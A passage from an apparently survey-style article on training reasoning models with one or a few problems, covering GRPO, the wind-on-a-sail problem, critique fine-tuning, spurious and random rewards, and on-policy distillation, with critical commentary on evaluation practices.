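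The evidence for hard problems weakens the most when only test problems newer than the base model count. LIMO's difficulty ablation and the OpenThoughts filters were scored on older mathematics tests. Du and colleagues compared training problems grouped by pass rate, using contest problems from 2024 and 2025 as the test, some of them newer than Qwen2.5. They found no clear advantage for hard problems over easy ones.

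## Training on a single problem

A few hundred examples gave Qwen2.5 models most of the gain from long traces, so several groups tested how few were needed. Most of them used reinforcement learning with checkable answers, in which the model writes its own attempts at a problem and a program compares each final answer with the known one. Training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, so no teacher has to write a trace. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares the two methods theoretically, modeling SFT as receiving the solution paths and reinforcement learning as having to find them in the model's own attempts.

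A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of attempts, often eight, and scores attempt i by

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the group provides no signal. For a problem with pass rate p, the chance of a mixed group is 1 − p<sup>8</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>8</sup>, which is 99% at a pass rate of 50%, 39% at 6% and 8% at 1%. This is why reinforcement learning needs problems that the student sometimes solves.

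### One problem about wind on a sail

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on copies of a single problem, with 1,024 attempts at each step. Training on a problem about wind on a sail raised the model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 72.8% and its average over six mathematics tests from 17.6% to 35.0%. A problem about a line cutting a circle gave slightly higher scores, 73.6% and 35.7%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems that included both gave 73.6% and 35.9%.

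To choose the problems, the researchers first trained the model on all 1,209 for 500 steps and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied between epochs. This required a full run on the larger set, but the choice mattered little. Of the 14 problems they tried individually, from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking, 12 raised the MATH500 score by 28 to 38 points.

The wind problem ranked first, but it is not difficult. Wind pressure on a sail varies with the sail's area and the cube of the wind speed, and the solver must find the speed that gives a certain pressure. The answer is the cube root of 2,048, about 12.70, but the dataset lists 12.8. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 57.8% of 128 attempts and 12.8 in 6.3%. A pass rate based on the listed answer would make the problem look hard, although the model could usually solve it. The wrong label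 may also explain the top ranking, since accuracy measured against it had to climb from about 6% to nearly 100%.

The model solved the circle problem in 21.9% of attempts, which is less than the "high probability" Wang, Yang and colleagues claim for both problems. Still, LIMO's July filters would almost certainly have rejected both, because a strong reasoning model should solve them nearly every time.

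Two problems improved the model much less than the rest. One had a wrong label that the model almost never produced, and training on it raised the MATH500 score by 18 points. The other was a probability question too hard for the model, and it raised the score by only 9. Both kinds of problem affect the algorithm in the same way, because neither produces rewards.

Training on only the hard part of the wind problem, the cube root, didn't help either. The average across the six tests was 30.0%, compared with 35.0% for the full problem. The researchers suggest that the other steps give the model more room to vary its reasoning.

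The model's accuracy on the wind problem approached 100% before step 100, but its average score on the six tests rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the later gain to a term added to the loss that rewards varied output and so causes occasional mistakes. If one attempt in eight fails, the formula gives it a score of −2.6 and each successful attempt +0.4, so even rare failures produce a strong signal. By step 1,860, the model's solutions to the training problem had become multilingual gibberish mixed with the correct calculation, but its answers to test problems still read normally.

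### Much of the gain is learning to finish an answer

Several controls suggest that the single problem taught the model very little mathematics. Rewarding any response that put an answer in a box, right or wrong, raised accuracy on MATH500 to 65.4% and produced about four fifths of the gain from rewarding right answers. Grading the untrained model's responses with a language model that ignored the box gave almost the same accuracy, so the untrained model was not simply leaving right answers outside the box. But about 40% of its responses ended in repetition, which may have kept many of them from reaching an answer. Kopiczko and colleagues had found a similar problem after one epoch of SFT.

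The researchers also put the wind problem and a solution written by the model into the prompt, without any training. This raised the 7-billion-parameter version's MATH500 score from 51.0% to 75.4%, compared with 79.2% after reinforcement learning on the problem. The model evidently had most of the ability already, since one worked example in its prompt raised its score by 24 points.

The reported scores are probably a little high, because Wang, Yang and colleagues saved the model every 20 steps and reported the version with the best average on the tests themselves. This has less effect on the comparison with the model trained on 1,209 problems, because they chose that model in the same way.

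Results outside the Qwen2.5-Math family were weaker. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved its average by only 1.5 points with one problem and 2.3 with the full set. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 already wrote long traces, and it gained 6.9 points from one problem and 11.7 from the full set.

### Six hundred critiques of one problem

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, returned to supervised training with critique fine-tuning. The prompt contains a problem and an attempted solution, and the model learns to write a critique of the attempt instead of solving the problem. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) had introduced this method with larger datasets. For each of four problems from the reinforcement learning study, ten open models wrote ten solutions each, and seven stronger models critiqued every solution.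 After filtering, 600 critiques remained per problem.

Training on critiques of the wind problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on six tests from 27.3% to 42.2% and took about 5 GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning on the same problem raised the average to 40.2% and took more than 120 GPU-hours. Wang, Nie and colleagues selected the final model on separate validation problems, which is sounder than selecting it on the tests. However, a standardised evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues put the untrained model's average at 32.2%. Measured from there, the gain is 10 points. On AIME24, the trained model scored 18.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 20.7% in that evaluation.

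Fine-tuning on 600 correct solutions to the same problem lowered the average to 22.9%. Critiques may work better because they cover many different attempts and errors. Using solutions from a single model instead of ten lowered the final average by about 4 points, which fits this explanation.

The critiques did not have to be reliable. The paper's sample critique miscalculates 1,728 × 4 / 256 as 32 instead of 27, and on that basis approves a solution that gives the wind speed as 12.

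The study is one of the few to compare seed problems of different difficulty. A language model graded 100 attempts by Qwen2.5-Math-7B at each problem, giving half a point for partly correct ones. The table lists these scores with the results of both kinds of training. Its last column uses each run's best MATH500 score, so the gain for the wind problem is slightly larger than the one given above.

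| Training problem | Score of the 7B model's attempts, out of 100 | Six-test average after critique training (7B) | MATH500 gain from reinforcement learning (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common divisors of two numbers | 93 | 37.9 | +34.6 |
| Line cutting a circle | 83 | 38.7 | +38.4 |
| Wind on a sail | 49 | 42.2 | +38.0 |
| 2,023rd derivative of xe<sup>x</sup> | 10 | 36.3 | +36.2 |

Wang, Nie and colleagues conclude that moderately difficult problems work best because they draw a mixture of right and wrong attempts. That is plausible, but it depends on one problem that beat the next best by 3.5 points. Also, the grades are for the student's attempts, while the critiques covered attempts by ten other models, several of them much stronger. The derivative problem is hard partly because of its garbled wording, which asks for a "y-intercept on the x-axis". The table does show that both kinds of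 training worked across a very wide range of difficulty.

### Random rewards also raise Qwen's scores

If one problem is enough, the reward may not need to carry much information. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large problem set with weaker rewards in place of the true one. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH500 in their evaluation, but 64.3% in the standardised evaluation that Wang, Nie and colleagues cite. The last column uses the higher figure and is only a rough guide, since the prompts may differ.

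| Reward | MATH500 gain reported | Gain over the standardised baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Most common answer among the model's own attempts | +27.1 | +12.2 |
| Correct answer, one training problem | +26.0 | +11.1 |
| Particular wrong answer | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Coin toss | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any boxed answer | +13.8 | −1.1 |

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers, comparing the papers' baselines with official or standardised scores. Part of the gain from uninformative rewards thus seems to come from making up for a poor starting prompt. In a later post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the group found a meaningless prompt that raised the same model's MATH500 score by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt.

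Shao and colleagues attribute another part of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code. Before training, 65% of its MATH500 responses contained code. The model could not run the code but guessed its output, often accurately. Of these responses, 60.9% were correct, compared with 28.0% of the others. After training with the uninformative rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. Simply making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy to 64.4%, while the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

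Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because GRPO clips large changes in a response's probability. Shao and colleagues show that this clipping leaves a bias towards text the model already tended to write. Without it, the effects of random rewards should cancel out over many updates, since the scores average zero. Runs without clipping showed no dependable gain, though some improved by chance.

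The effect mostly did not carry over to other model families. Llama3 and OLMo2 models stayed about the same or got worse with random or wrong rewards. The researchers repeated the one-problem training on ten models, and it worked consistently on the Qwen models but often failed on the others. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, correct rewards clearly gave the best results, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. In their 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues write that large gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

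Researchers still disagree about what causes these gains. Wu and colleagues attributed them to contamination of Qwen2.5 with test problems. Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that such gains can also occur without contamination. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, adds the starting model's general strength as a third explanation and considers the question open, since the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports training an OLMo-2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. Results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the tokens, so the prompt alone can determine which behaviour the training strengthens.

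Training on one problem therefore improves Qwen models mostly by eliciting abilities they already have, including finishing an answer and writing Python as well as mathematical reasoning. Rewarding correct answers does seem to add something more, since it still helped when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from responses containing Python, while rewarding any boxed answer no longer did.

### How hard the one problem should be

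*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the best test of whether a problem's difficulty matters. It used on-policy distillation, in which a teacher's signal for each token replaces the reward for right answers. The student, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, solved one of the three training problems in all eight attempts, another in four and the third in none. All three worked about equally well, even though the student never solved the hardest one during training.

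After 300 steps, training on a single problem gave 68.5% on three mathematics tests, compared with 69.8% for training on about 17,000 problems. By step 1,000 the gap had widened, with 72.1% for the full set and 68.4% for the single problem.

This suggests that a problem can be too hard for reinforcement learning because the model earns too little reward, not because it writes its own attempts. Among problems the model can sometimes solve, difficulty matters little for reinforcement learning, and Du and colleagues found much the same for imitation. LIMO could use problems that a small model always failed, whereas reinforcement learning on such problems helped less than rewarding the answer format alone.

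In *One Sample to Rule Them All*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), including LIMO co-author Pengfei Liu, choose a single training problem for the range of skills it requires rather than its difficulty. After reinforcement learning on one prealgebra problem, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 29.2% across mathematics, the sciences and other subjects, compared with 25.0% after training on the 1,389 problems from *LIMR*. Both versions scored 38.0% in mathematics, so the advantage came from the other subjects, including the sciences. Putting the same prealgebra problem in the model's prompt, without any reinforcement learning, raised its average from 6.4% to 19.4%, more than half of the gain from training on it.

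They report still better results from a problem that language models wrote to combine biology, chemistry and physics. The task is to find how many photons it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds in a short piece of DNA. By the problem's figures, breaking the bonds takes 600 kilojoules per mole and two photons supply 598.5, so the correct answer is three, but the label is two. As with the wind problem, training still worked with a slightly wrong answer.

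Training on a few more problems closes most of the remaining gap to a full dataset. The R1-distilled model of Wang, Yang and colleagues gained 10.5 points from training on 16 problems, compared with 11.7 points from 1,209. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, training on 16 problems chosen to differ in meaning worked as well as training on the full set.
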